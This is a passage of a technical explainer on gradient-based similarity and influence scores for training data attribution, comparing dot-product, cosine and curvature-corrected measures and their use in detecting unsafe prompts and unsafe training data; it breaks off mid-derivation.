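# What gradient similarity measures capture, and what that means for detecting unsafe prompts and training data

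## What gradients, influence scores and similarity measures are

Gradient similarity compares two examples, such as two sentences or two images, by the change each would make to a machine-learning model trained on it. Two examples are similar when they would push the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, in the same direction. Researchers use the comparison mostly for training data attribution, which means tracing something a model does back to the training examples responsible for it. Safety researchers also use it to flag prompts that request something harmful and to find training examples that would teach a model to behave badly. There are several gradient similarity scores, and they can rank the same examples in opposite orders even though they are calculated from the same quantities.

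### Loss, gradient and training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model, for instance, takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to make the outputs fit a set of examples. The loss is a number that measures how poor an output is. For classifiers and language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

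Now take one example, $z$, and nudge a single parameter upwards. The loss on $z$ rises or falls at some rate, and that rate is the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameter. The list of these rates for all the parameters is the per-example gradient:

$$g_z = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $\ell$ for the loss. The list is as long as the model is large, which for a language model can mean billions of entries, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, point out. It helps to picture it as an arrow. The arrow points the way in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, and its length, the gradient norm $\|g_z\|$, gives the steepness of the rise. (The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)

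In logistic regression, a simple classifier for two classes, the gradient for an example is the input multiplied by the probability that the model gave to the wrong class, with a plus or minus sign for the label (Koh and Liang, 2017, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*). The multiplier is 0.01 when the model is right with 99 per cent confidence and 0.99 when it is wrong with the same confidence, so for inputs of equal size the second gradient is 99 times as long. The relationship is less exact in deep networks, but a large norm, or gradient length, still often means that the model is currently doing badly on that example.

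Training by gradient descent moves the parameters a little way against the arrow:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g_z$$

The small positive number $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. Engineers also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Checkpoints matter here because a gradient depends on $\theta$, so the same sentence has a different gradient early in training than at the end.

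### What one step does to another example

Let $q$ be a second example, called the query. We want to know how one training step on $z$ changes the model's loss on $q$.

For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the loss on $q$ behaves almost like a straight line:

$$\ell(q, \theta + \Delta) \approx \ell(q, \theta) + g_q \cdot \Delta$$

The dot is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The training step sets $\Delta = -\eta\, g_z$, and putting that in gives

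$$\ell(q, \theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(q, \theta) \approx -\eta\; g_q \cdot g_z$$

Nearly everything in the field relies on this derivation. Training on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$ when the dot product is positive and raises it when the dot product is negative, a rule that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) restates. If the gradients are perpendicular, training on $z$ does not change the loss on $q$ to first order.

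The approximation drops terms of order $\eta^2$, so it should hold for small steps. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each update had a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the approximation works for single steps, but much weaker evidence that it works over thousands of steps, because each step changes the gradients used in the next.

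Language models are usually trained with an optimizer called Adam, which smooths the gradient over past steps and rescales each entry by how large that entry has recently been. As a result, the training step does not point directly opposite $g_z$. Liu and colleagues' attribution software can convert a raw gradient into Adam's update direction for methods that account for Adam, but the plain dot product is not one of them.

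### Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos

The dot product of two per-example gradients is the score known as Grad-Dot. It mixes two things, length and direction, and a line of school geometry separates them. Expanding the squared distance between the tips of the two arrows gives

$$\|g_q - g_z\|^2 = \|g_q\|^2 + \|g_z\|^2 - 2\, g_q \cdot g_z$$

while the law of cosines, with $\varphi$ the angle between the arrows, gives the same expression with $2\,\|g_q\|\,\|g_z\| \cos\varphi$ as its last term. So

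$$\text{Grad-Dot}(q, z) = g_q \cdot g_z = \|g_q\|\,\|g_z\| \cos\varphi$$

Dividing by both norms leaves the cosine alone:

$$\text{Grad-Cos}(q, z) = \frac{g_q \cdot g_z}{\|g_q\|\,\|g_z\|} = \cos\varphi$$

Grad-Cos runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). Grad-Dot has no upper or lower limit.

Both scores appear in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, in which Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) define similarity in terms of the network itself. If the network is adjusted just enough to shift its output on input A by a small amount, its output on input B shifts by about that amount times the dot product of the two gradients, divided by the squared norm of A's gradient. Swapping A and B changes this ratio, so they also proposed the plain dot product and the cosine, which are symmetric. They used gradients of the network's output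 instead of the loss because, they argued, noisy labels make the loss gradients of a fully trained network point in more or less random directions. Most later work uses the loss anyway. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) derive the matching result for the loss, which is that a step that lowers the loss on $z$ by $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss on $q$ by about $\varepsilon\,(g_q \cdot g_z)/\|g_z\|^2$.

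Both the dot product and the cosine can be read as measuring the effect of a training step. For a fixed query, the dot product ranks examples by the effect of a step at a fixed learning rate, while the cosine ranks them by the effect of a step of fixed length. Ordinary gradient descent holds the learning rate constant, so longer gradients produce longer steps. This favours the dot product if the aim is to predict what training does.

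### A worked example

In a model with two parameters, the gradient might be (1, 0) for the query, (0.9, 0.1) for example A and (3, 12) for example B. The dot products with the query's gradient are $1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$ for A and $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 12 = 3$ for B.

| | A = (0.9, 0.1) | B = (3, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.91 | 12.37 |
| Grad-Dot with the query | 0.9 | 3 |
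| Grad-Cos with the query | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Fall in the query's loss after one step, learning rate 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.003 |
| Fall in the query's loss per unit fall in the example's own loss | 1.10 | 0.02 |

Grad-Cos scores A far higher than B because A's gradient points in almost the same direction as the query's, while B's points mostly elsewhere. Grad-Dot scores B higher because it also counts length. B's gradient is so long that its small component along the query's direction is still longer than A's entire gradient, and one small step on B lowers the query's loss more than three times as much as a step on A.

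Training on B moves the model almost entirely along the second axis. To first order, this movement doesn't change the query's loss, but it may change the losses of other examples. A seems the sensible choice for the example that most resembles the query, but at this learning rate, training on B would improve the model on the query the most.

### Influence functions and relative influence

It is harder to predict how a finished model would differ if a training example had never been in the data than to predict the effect of a single training step. One could delete the example and retrain, but doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much computation. Koh and Liang instead used the influence function, a shortcut from robust statistics that Cook and Weisberg had studied around 1980.

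The shortcut needs the Hessian, $H$, which is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient describes the slope of the loss, and the Hessian describes how that slope changes as the parameters change. The loss curves sharply along some directions and is nearly flat along others.

Suppose training has reached the bottom, so that the average gradient over the training set is zero. Now give example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. This adds $\varepsilon\, g_z$ to the gradient, and the parameters must shift by some $\delta$ that brings the total back to zero. To first order that requires $H\delta + \varepsilon\, g_z = 0$, and therefore $\delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$. The effect on the query follows by the same straight-line argument as before, and the score is

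$$\text{IF}(q, z) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

With this sign, a positive score means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the query's loss. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because they report the change in loss directly. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted rise in the query's loss is about $\text{IF}(q,z)/n$.

Without $H^{-1}$, the influence score reduces to Grad-Dot. The inverse Hessian shrinks a gradient's components along sharply curved directions and magnifies those along flat ones. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points, since it limits parameter changes that would greatly increase the loss on many of them.

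The number of entries in a Hessian is the square of the number of parameters, so even a network with a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, all of which count as curvature correction. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. DataInf swaps the order of averaging and inverting to get a formula that takes little compute. TRAK compresses the gradients first. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a strictly convex loss, which is not true of neural networks.

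Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had a different complaint. The training examples with the highest influence are often outliers or mislabelled, and the same few turn up for many unrelated queries. Their remedy is a budget: among all the reweightings that move the parameters by no more than a fixed distance, which example changes the query's loss most? The answer divides the influence by the size of the parameter shift:

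$$\text{RelatIF}(q, z) = \frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z}{\|H^{-1} g_z\|}$$

For a fixed query, this gives the same ranking as the cosine between $-g_q$, the direction in which the query's loss falls fastest, and $-H^{-1} g_z$, the direction in which extra weight on $z$ would move the parameters. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead, and divides by $\sqrt{g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z}$. Relative influence therefore normalizes the influence function roughly as Grad-Cos normalizes Grad-Dot.

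Relative influence matches the plain cosine only roughly, because curvature can change the angles between gradients. If the training loss in the example of A and B curves a hundred times more sharply along the second axis than along the first, so that $H$ has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then $H^{-1}$ turns B's gradient from (3, 12) into (3, 0.12). The influence scores are still 0.9 for A and 3 for B, but B's relative influence is 0.999, almost the same as A's 1.000. Their plain cosines were 0.24 for B and 0.99 for A. Whether B is an oddity or an almost perfect match therefore depends on the curvature, which can't be determined from the two gradients alone.

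### TracIn

Garima and colleagues measure influence over the actual training run instead of an imaginary retraining. Each time the model takes a step on $z$, they record how much the loss on $q$ falls, and they add up these amounts. If each step uses one example, the totals for all the training examples sum exactly to the fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Examples with a positive total are called proponents of the query, and those with a negative total are called opponents.

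Replaying every step is impractical, so the usable version substitutes the first-order formula and evaluates it at saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$:

$$\text{TracIn}(q, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \; g_q(\theta_i) \cdot g_z(\theta_i)$$

With a single checkpoint, this is Grad-Dot times a learning rate, but the choice of checkpoint matters. By the end of training, the loss has levelled off and the gradients are small. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of the run tracked the full first-order score better than the last one did.

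TracIn estimates how much the model learned from an example during training, while the influence function estimates the effect of deleting the example. These can differ when a dataset holds two copies of a sentence. Deleting one copy may change almost nothing, so an accurate estimate of the effect of deletion is near zero for each, but TracIn assigns influence to both because the model learned from both. TracIn needs no Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum, but it does need checkpoints, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks. For that situation, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) shows that Grad-Dot at the final parameters is a first-order approximation to training the model a little further with and without $z$, and that influence functions are the second-order counterpart.

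### Making gradients small enough to compare

Storing a billion numbers for each of a hundred thousand examples is hopeless, and two devices are common for getting round it.

One way to shorten gradients is to take them with respect to fewer parameters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a way to adapt a large model by training few parameters. It freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each chosen one a correction, the product of two thin matrices, and trains only these thin matrices. These additions are the LoRA adapter. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while its adapter has 65,536 if the inner width is 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. A gradient over the adapter alone is correspondingly short, but it leaves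 out whatever the frozen weights would have contributed.

The other technique is random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same matrix of random numbers, suitably scaled. The matrix has few rows and very many columns, so it turns a long list into a short one. The dot product of two shortened gradients equals the true dot product on average, and keeping more rows reduces the noise. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which *GraSS* (2025) states for this setting, guarantees that to keep all the distances among $n$ gradients accurate to within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$, the number of rows need only grow in proportion to $\log n / \epsilon^2$. The random matrix can take up tens of gigabytes for a one-billion-parameter model. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids such a large matrix by projecting two factors of each layer's gradient separately, which still gives the correct dot product on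 average.

In a linear layer, each token's contribution to the gradient is the product of the layer's input activation $a$ and an error signal $e$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For two examples of one token each, the dot product of the layer's gradients is $(a \cdot a')(e \cdot e')$, which is near zero if either factor is. For longer texts, it is the sum of such terms over every pair of tokens, one from each text. Two examples therefore have a large dot product when both the layer's inputs are similar and similar changes to its output would reduce the loss.

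A random projection that is accurate enough for Grad-Dot may be too coarse for scores that include an inverse Hessian, such as influence functions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that projection without a stabilising term preserves influence in general only if the projection matrix has at least as many rows as the rank of the curvature matrix. In large networks, that rank is typically close to the number of training examples. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the curvature matrix, a standard stabilising method, can greatly reduce the number of rows needed.

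Such efficiency gains now make these computations feasible for very large models. Liu and colleagues run several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs.

### Two uses in safety and three views of the scores

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) detects unsafe prompts. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure", computes the gradient, and flags the prompt if that gradient has a high cosine similarity with the gradients of known unsafe prompts. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies gradient similarity to training examples. It projects each example's gradient down to 8,192 numbers, ranks the training set by cosine similarity with the gradients of a small collection of known unsafe examples, and removes the highest-ranked examples.

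The formula is nearly the same for training data and prompts, but it is tested differently. For training data, an engineer can remove a flagged example, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. A flagged prompt was never going to be used in training, so the step on "Sure" is hypothetical, and the natural test is whether the flagged prompts really are unsafe.

Researchers hold three views about what the scores measure. The first is that a gradient's direction is the signal and its size is mostly noise. This view favours cosine similarity, which did best when *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared such measures. The second is that a score is a prediction about training, to be judged by whether adding or removing examples changes the model as predicted. The third and most sceptical view is that the scores largely reflect structure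 shared by nearly all examples. If so, a high similarity between a prompt and a known unsafe one may have little to do with whether the prompt is unsafe.

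## The view that direction is the signal and size is noise

The case for Grad-Cos comes mostly from research on explaining predictions. If a classifier labels a photograph as a cat, one way to explain the label is to show the user a training photograph that the model treats as similar.

Barshan and colleagues measured how often influence functions return the same few outliers. They trained logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and looked up the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images. The searches returned only 2,704 different images. On average, the model gave those images' own labels a probability of 0.168, so the typical image offered as an explanation was one the model got wrong. Relative influence returned 8,582 different images, with an average probability of 0.929. The pattern was the same for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset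 of photographs in ten classes.

Another of their models predicted the language of a surname. For the Russian surname "Vasyukov", the influence function picked out Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. Relative influence picked out other names ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov, which a user trying to understand the prediction would prefer.

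In Barshan and colleagues' geometric explanation, an outlier such as B in the earlier worked example can score highly just because its gradient is long. Length reflects how much an example disturbs the model in general, so on this view only the angle indicates whether the example is related to the query.

### Three tests of fourteen scores

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 scores under the same conditions. Five used gradients: Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, the influence function, relative influence and the Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian with another measure of curvature, the Fisher information matrix. The other nine compared raw inputs or hidden activations (the numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute). The six datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10 for images, TREC and AGNews for text, and Vehicle and Segment for tables of measurements. The models were logistic regression and small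 neural networks, the largest with 2.2 million parameters.

The model randomization test checks whether a score ranks the training examples differently in a trained model than in one with random parameters. A score that gives the same ranking in both fails, because it can't depend on anything the model learned.

In the identical class test, a score passes on a test example if the top-ranked training example belongs to the class the model predicted.

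The identical subclass test is harder. The researchers randomly grouped a dataset's classes into two new ones, A and B, and trained the model on only those labels. Cats, frogs and trucks might all be labeled A. A score passes if the training example it ranks highest for a cat is another cat, even though cats and trucks have the same label.

Hanawa and colleagues ran each test ten times, training a new model and drawing 500 test examples each time. All five gradient scores passed the randomization test. The success rates on the other two, averaged over datasets and models, were far apart:

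| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Cosine of all hidden activations | 0.871 | 0.738 |

Grad-Cos scored at least 0.97 on the identical class test with every combination of dataset and model. It also did well on a stricter version, in which all ten top-ranked training examples must have the right class. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Grad-Cos passed for 92 per cent of test images, Grad-Dot for 15 per cent and the influence function for none.

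The subclass result is weaker than it looks in the table. With the same network, Grad-Cos found the right subclass for 43 per cent of test images, while the cosine of hidden activations found it for 50 per cent. With the larger MobileNetV2, the figures were 54 and 71 per cent. The table's average for hidden activations also leaves out logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Over the seven neural networks alone, the hidden-activation cosine averages 0.74 and Grad-Cos 0.72.

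Hanawa and colleagues ruled out the hidden-activation score because it failed the randomization test. On MNIST, its rankings from the trained and random models correlated at 0.78, which is a fair reason to distrust it as an account of what the model learned. But it was about as good as Grad-Cos at finding a training photograph of the same kind of thing, and it needed no gradients.

### Why long gradients win dot products

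Suppose training example $i$ is a good match for the query $q$ and example $j$ is a bad one. A cosine is never more than 1, so the Grad-Dot score of $i$ is at most $\|g_q\|\,\|g_i\|$. Example $j$ therefore outranks $i$ whenever

$$\|g_i\| < \|g_j\| \cos(g_q, g_j)$$

This condition is sufficient whatever the angle between $i$ and the query. If $j$'s gradient is 50 times as long as $i$'s, any cosine above 0.02 between $j$ and the query puts $j$ ahead, even if $i$ points in exactly the query's direction. The influence function and the Fisher kernel have the same weakness, because each is also a dot product, taken after multiplying both gradients by the inverse square root of a curvature matrix.

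The condition would matter little if all gradients had about the same norm. Hanawa and colleagues therefore plotted the gradient norms of all the training examples for the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, alongside those of the examples that each score selected. Few training examples had very large gradient norms, but Grad-Dot, the influence function and the Fisher kernel selected only from those few. They repeatedly selected the same images for test images of different classes, so the cosine made almost no difference to their rankings.

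If length is the problem, normalizing should improve the other scores too, and it mostly did. The Fisher kernel's identical-class rate on this network rose from 0.20 to 0.93. Normalizing the influence function, which gives relative influence, raised its rate from 0.29 to 0.99 with a recurrent network on TREC.

The exception was CIFAR-10, where normalizing the influence function raised its rate only from 0.10, which is what guessing gives, to 0.12. The plain cosine of the same gradients scored 0.99, so the inverse Hessian, or the approximation to it, must have distorted the directions, and length cannot explain the low rate. Outside CIFAR-10, relative influence averaged about 0.91, so much of the gap between it and Grad-Cos comes from a single dataset.

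Barshan and colleagues, however, got sensible-looking photographs from relative influence on CIFAR-10. Damping, the stabilising constant $\lambda$ added to the Hessian's diagonal, may account for some of the disagreement. Bacha and George work out what happens when $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature:

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I$$

When the damping constant is large enough, the Hessian no longer affects the ranking, and relative influence ranks training examples just as Grad-Cos does. Barshan and colleagues used a damping constant of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a hundred times larger than in their other experiments. Their good results there may come partly from nearly removing the curvature correction.

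### Why gradients carry class information

For a linear classifier, it is possible to see exactly what Grad-Cos measures. The model has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies each row by the input $x$ and turns the results into probabilities $p$. The residual is $r = p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the label $y$ and zeros elsewhere. It is the error signal of this single linear layer, and $x$ is the layer's input activation, so the product formula given earlier for linear layers becomes

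$$g \cdot g' = (r \cdot r')(x \cdot x')$$

and dividing by the norms, which factor in the same way, gives

$$\text{Grad-Cos} = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

The residual is negative or zero at the label and positive or zero everywhere else. If two examples have the same label, their residuals have the same pattern of signs, so $\cos(r, r')$ cannot be negative. If the labels differ, the two residuals have opposite signs at each of the two labels, which lowers the cosine.

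Suppose the classes are cat, dog and car, and the model gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A second cat picture with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the cosine between the two is 0.99. A dog picture with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has the residual (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and its cosine with the first cat picture is −0.84. When two examples have different labels, the cosine is positive only if the model gives a lot of probability to the same third class on both.

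Hanawa and colleagues checked that residuals matter in deep networks too, by comparing pairs of CIFAR-10 images from the same class and from different classes. On the subclass test, however, the residual cosine alone did about as well as chance. This is because the test has only two classes, so every residual is a positive multiple of (−1, 1) for class A or (1, −1) for class B. The cosine between two residuals is then 1 if the labels match and −1 if they do not. All the training examples in class A tie, whether they are cats or trucks, so any information about subclasses has to come from the input factor, which in a deep network is the activations entering each layer.

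This derivation explains why gradients contain class information, but not why the cosine beats the dot product. Norms are positive, so Grad-Dot always has the same sign as Grad-Cos, and in a linear model it also favours the right class. In the full results, Grad-Dot's identical-class rate averaged 0.90 over the six logistic regressions but only 0.53 over the seven neural networks. Long gradients are mostly a problem in deep networks, where the factorization no longer holds for the whole gradient.

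The advantage also depends on the labels. GradSafe pairs every prompt with the same reply, "Sure", so all prompts in effect share a label. At the output layer, the cosine between any two prompts' residuals therefore cannot be negative, whether the prompts are safe or not. The near-perfect result on the identical class test is thus not evidence that Grad-Cos can separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

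### How the view spread

The recommendation soon appeared in the documentation of Alibi, an open-source library for explaining models. The page *Similarity explanations* cites Hanawa and colleagues and warns that Grad-Dot fails the identical class test. It describes the cosine as insensitive to outliers with large gradients, although its sample code still selects Grad-Dot.

Developers of language-model tools often choose the cosine for the more practical reason that gradient size varies with text length. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses the cosine to stop long answers from dominating. *Grad Detect* (2026), which detects false statements by language models, gives the same reason and adds that vocabulary also affects gradient size.

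Bacha and George chose Grad-Cos for images because of the three tests. Their method finds the training images with the highest cosine, then differentiates the score with respect to the pixels to show which parts of each image most affect it. In one experiment they put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep, and the resulting model often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard tool for highlighting the important parts of a test image, highlighted the sheep and couldn't reveal the role of the square, because the test image didn't contain one. Grad-Cos retrieved training pictures of sheep with the square, and the pixel map highlighted the square.

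Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, go further and treat the cosine ranking as ground truth. They compute the cosines between the LoRA gradients of many pairs of texts and train a small text encoder to reproduce them. The encoder compares texts without computing gradients, which makes scoring 35 times faster than computing influence on the original model. They prefer the cosine to the dot product because the dot product gives extra weight to examples with large gradients.

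One test was to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000 chats, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.007. On two such pools, the encoder scored 0.646 and 0.714, close to the 0.659 and 0.758 of LESS, which computes the gradients. But the same kind of encoder, not trained to imitate gradients, scored 0.544 and 0.554, so ordinary similarity of meaning accounts for most of the score. The trained encoder also imitates gradients poorly on unfamiliar kinds of data. In a separate experiment, the correlation between its rankings and the true gradient rankings fell from 0.60 on the kind of data it had learned from to 0.06 on web text.

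It is easy to check whether size is driving a score. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of attribution in reinforcement learning, includes a control that ranks examples by gradient norm alone, regardless of the behaviour being studied. If that ranking does as well as the score, the score's apparent accuracy comes from size.

For long documents, dividing by the norm may come too late to help. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. For any one token, the two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one is $1-p$ times as long. A token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence therefore contributes a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if that token states the fact in question.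 Grad-Cos adds up the token gradients before dividing by the norm, so the division doesn't change their relative sizes.

To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts and measured how well different scores recovered the documents stating each fact. Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos both recovered less than 35 per cent of them. In one hard setting with many decoy documents, Grad-Dot recovered 1 per cent. Switching to log-odds gradients raised this to 35 per cent, and it rose to 100 per cent when they also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. This supports the idea that size can hide the signal, but the score that recovered everything was still a dot product.

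### Plausible explanations and real effects

A serious objection to the evidence for Grad-Cos is that the tests it wins measure whether an explanation looks right to a person, not whether the training example affected the model. Hanawa and colleagues say they designed the class and subclass tests to measure plausibility, because people stop trusting an algorithm once they see it make apparent mistakes. Only the randomization test concerns faithfulness to the model, and every gradient score passed it, so it gives no reason to prefer Grad-Cos to the others.

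The identical class test is also easy to pass without measuring influence. A rule that returned any training example with the predicted label would score 100 per cent. And the test can penalise a correct answer. If a mislabelled photograph changed a prediction more than any other training example did, a score that ranked it first would be correct but would fail the test.

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) repeated the class and subclass tests on MNIST and added a search for deliberately mislabelled training images. One of their scores divides the dot product of output gradients by the norm of the training example's gradient, which for a fixed query gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. It passed the class test for 97.9 per cent of test images and the subclass test for 97.5 per cent. In the search for wrong labels, where random order scores 0.5 and perfect order scores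 1, it scored 0.030, so it ranked the mislabelled images almost last. The influence function passed the class test for only 10.7 per cent of images and the subclass test for 9.6 per cent, but scored 0.991 at finding wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, however, it passed the class test for 83.5 per cent of images and scored 0.907 at finding wrong labels, so one score can do well at both tasks.

Some evidence does connect direction with real effects. For each of 100 MNIST test images, Barshan and colleagues found the top-ranked training example under the influence function and under relative influence, which is normalized. They removed each example and retrained the logistic regression. Loss on the test image rose by an average of 0.0106 without the influence function's top-ranked example and 0.0084 without relative influence's, which are indistinguishable given standard errors of about 0.0025. But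 removing the influence function's top-ranked examples moved the parameters about ten times as far. In this simple model, normalizing found examples that mattered about as much to the query and far less to everything else.

Yolcu and colleagues also built a case in which the cause was known. They added the same mark to some of the training images of one digit, so the model learned to associate the mark with that digit. They then examined marked test images of other digits that the model misclassified as that one. The normalized score ranked a marked training image first in 97.7 per cent of cases, while the influence function never did. This is the best evidence that a high cosine can point to the real cause of a prediction, although the cause was easier to find here because marked images also resemble one another.

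Bacha and George took CIFAR-10 training images with a high cosine to a test image, kept only the 20 per cent of pixels that their method rated most important, and trained on the result for one extra step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, and it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent instead. The method had found pixels that matter, but Grad-Cos selected all the images, so the experiment doesn't show that the cosine chooses better images than the dot product would. Testing that would require comparing both scores with the effects of actual changes in training, such as the further training that Wei and colleagues used.

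Barshan and colleagues expect relative influence to suit a user who wants to understand one prediction. They do not claim it is better for every purpose, and they note that someone fitting a model to data with bad examples may well want to see the outliers too.

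## The view that a score should predict the effect of training

An engineer who scores training data usually plans to add or remove some of it, and needs the score to predict how that will change the model. For this purpose, the score should reflect how much an example changes the model, regardless of whether the top-ranked examples look related to the query. A score that drops gradient size or ignores curvature leaves out part of what determines that change.

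Defenders of this view can also answer Barshan and colleagues' objection that influence functions return the same few examples for unrelated queries. Those few examples may really affect how the model handles all of the queries. Wei and colleagues found something like this when they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to separate positive from negative film reviews. They measured how much each of 50 training sentences affected the loss on 100 test sentences, by training further with and without it instead of comparing gradients. For almost every test sentence, the same two training sentences had the largest effects: "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion". A score that picked a different, more similar-looking sentence each time would have been wrong about the effect of training, even if readers found its choices more satisfying. However, the 50 sentences were a small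 sample of the training set, so others may matter more.

### Further training as the standard

The obvious way to measure an example's effect is to delete it and retrain from scratch, but someone who downloads a finished model often can't do that. Wei and colleagues argue that such a person has no way to find out how much an example contributed in the past, and should ask how sensitive the model is to the example now. To measure this, they start from the finished model, train it a little more on the full training set, and record the query's loss. Then they go back to the finished model and do the same without example $i$. The effect of the example is the difference:

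$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\ell(q, \theta_{-i,\xi}) - \ell(q, \theta_{\text{all},\xi})\right]$$

Here $\theta_{\text{all},\xi}$ and $\theta_{-i,\xi}$ are the parameters after further training with and without the example, $\xi$ is the random order of the training data, and $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ is the average over such orders. The comparison with the full training set is needed because most networks aren't trained all the way to a minimum, so further training changes them even when no example is removed. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 random orders, which took about 1,000 GPU-hours for BERT alone.

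Gradient scores are approximations to this standard when the amount of further training is small. Let $R$ be the total training loss and $\Delta$ the change in the parameters. Over a short distance, further training amounts to minimising

$$\nabla R \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the change small. The minimum is at $\Delta = -\nabla R/\lambda$. Leaving out example $i$ takes $g_i$ out of $\nabla R$, which shifts the minimum by $g_i/\lambda$ and raises the query's loss by about $g_q \cdot g_i/\lambda$. That is Grad-Dot times a constant. With a curvature term in the objective, the shift becomes roughly $(H + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the total loss, and the result is the influence function with damping $\lambda$. Neither version divides by the length of $g_i$, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the normalization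 in Grad-Cos has no basis in the theory.

### How well the scores match it

Wei and colleagues compared the scores from eight methods with the effects of further training, using four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and the film reviews. For each method, they measured agreement by the cosine between the list of scores and the list of measured effects.

Grad-Dot scores generally agreed with the measured effects better than Grad-Cos scores did. Grad-Dot was among the best of all the methods at the start of further training, but its agreement fell as training went on. But the two methods were indistinguishable on one tabular dataset, and on CIFAR-10 the distribution of Grad-Cos scores looked more like the distribution of measured effects than Grad-Dot's did.

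DataInf is supposed to correct for curvature, but its scores were nearly the same as Grad-Dot's, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.95. Its formula is Grad-Dot with a separate weight for each layer, minus a correction term that appears to have been small.

Wei and colleagues computed more thorough influence functions with conjugate gradients and LiSSA, two iterative methods that find $H^{-1}g$ without storing $H$. These scores' agreement with further training held steady or rose over time, but it never reached Grad-Dot's early peak. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA on the three larger datasets and worse on the three smaller ones. TRAK, which normally averages over many models, did badly with only one.

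A simple model explains why Grad-Dot does well early and influence functions hold up later. Suppose the training loss is a bowl with constant curvature $H$, the model sits at the bottom, and example $z$ then gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in each of $k$ gradient steps. The parameters shift by

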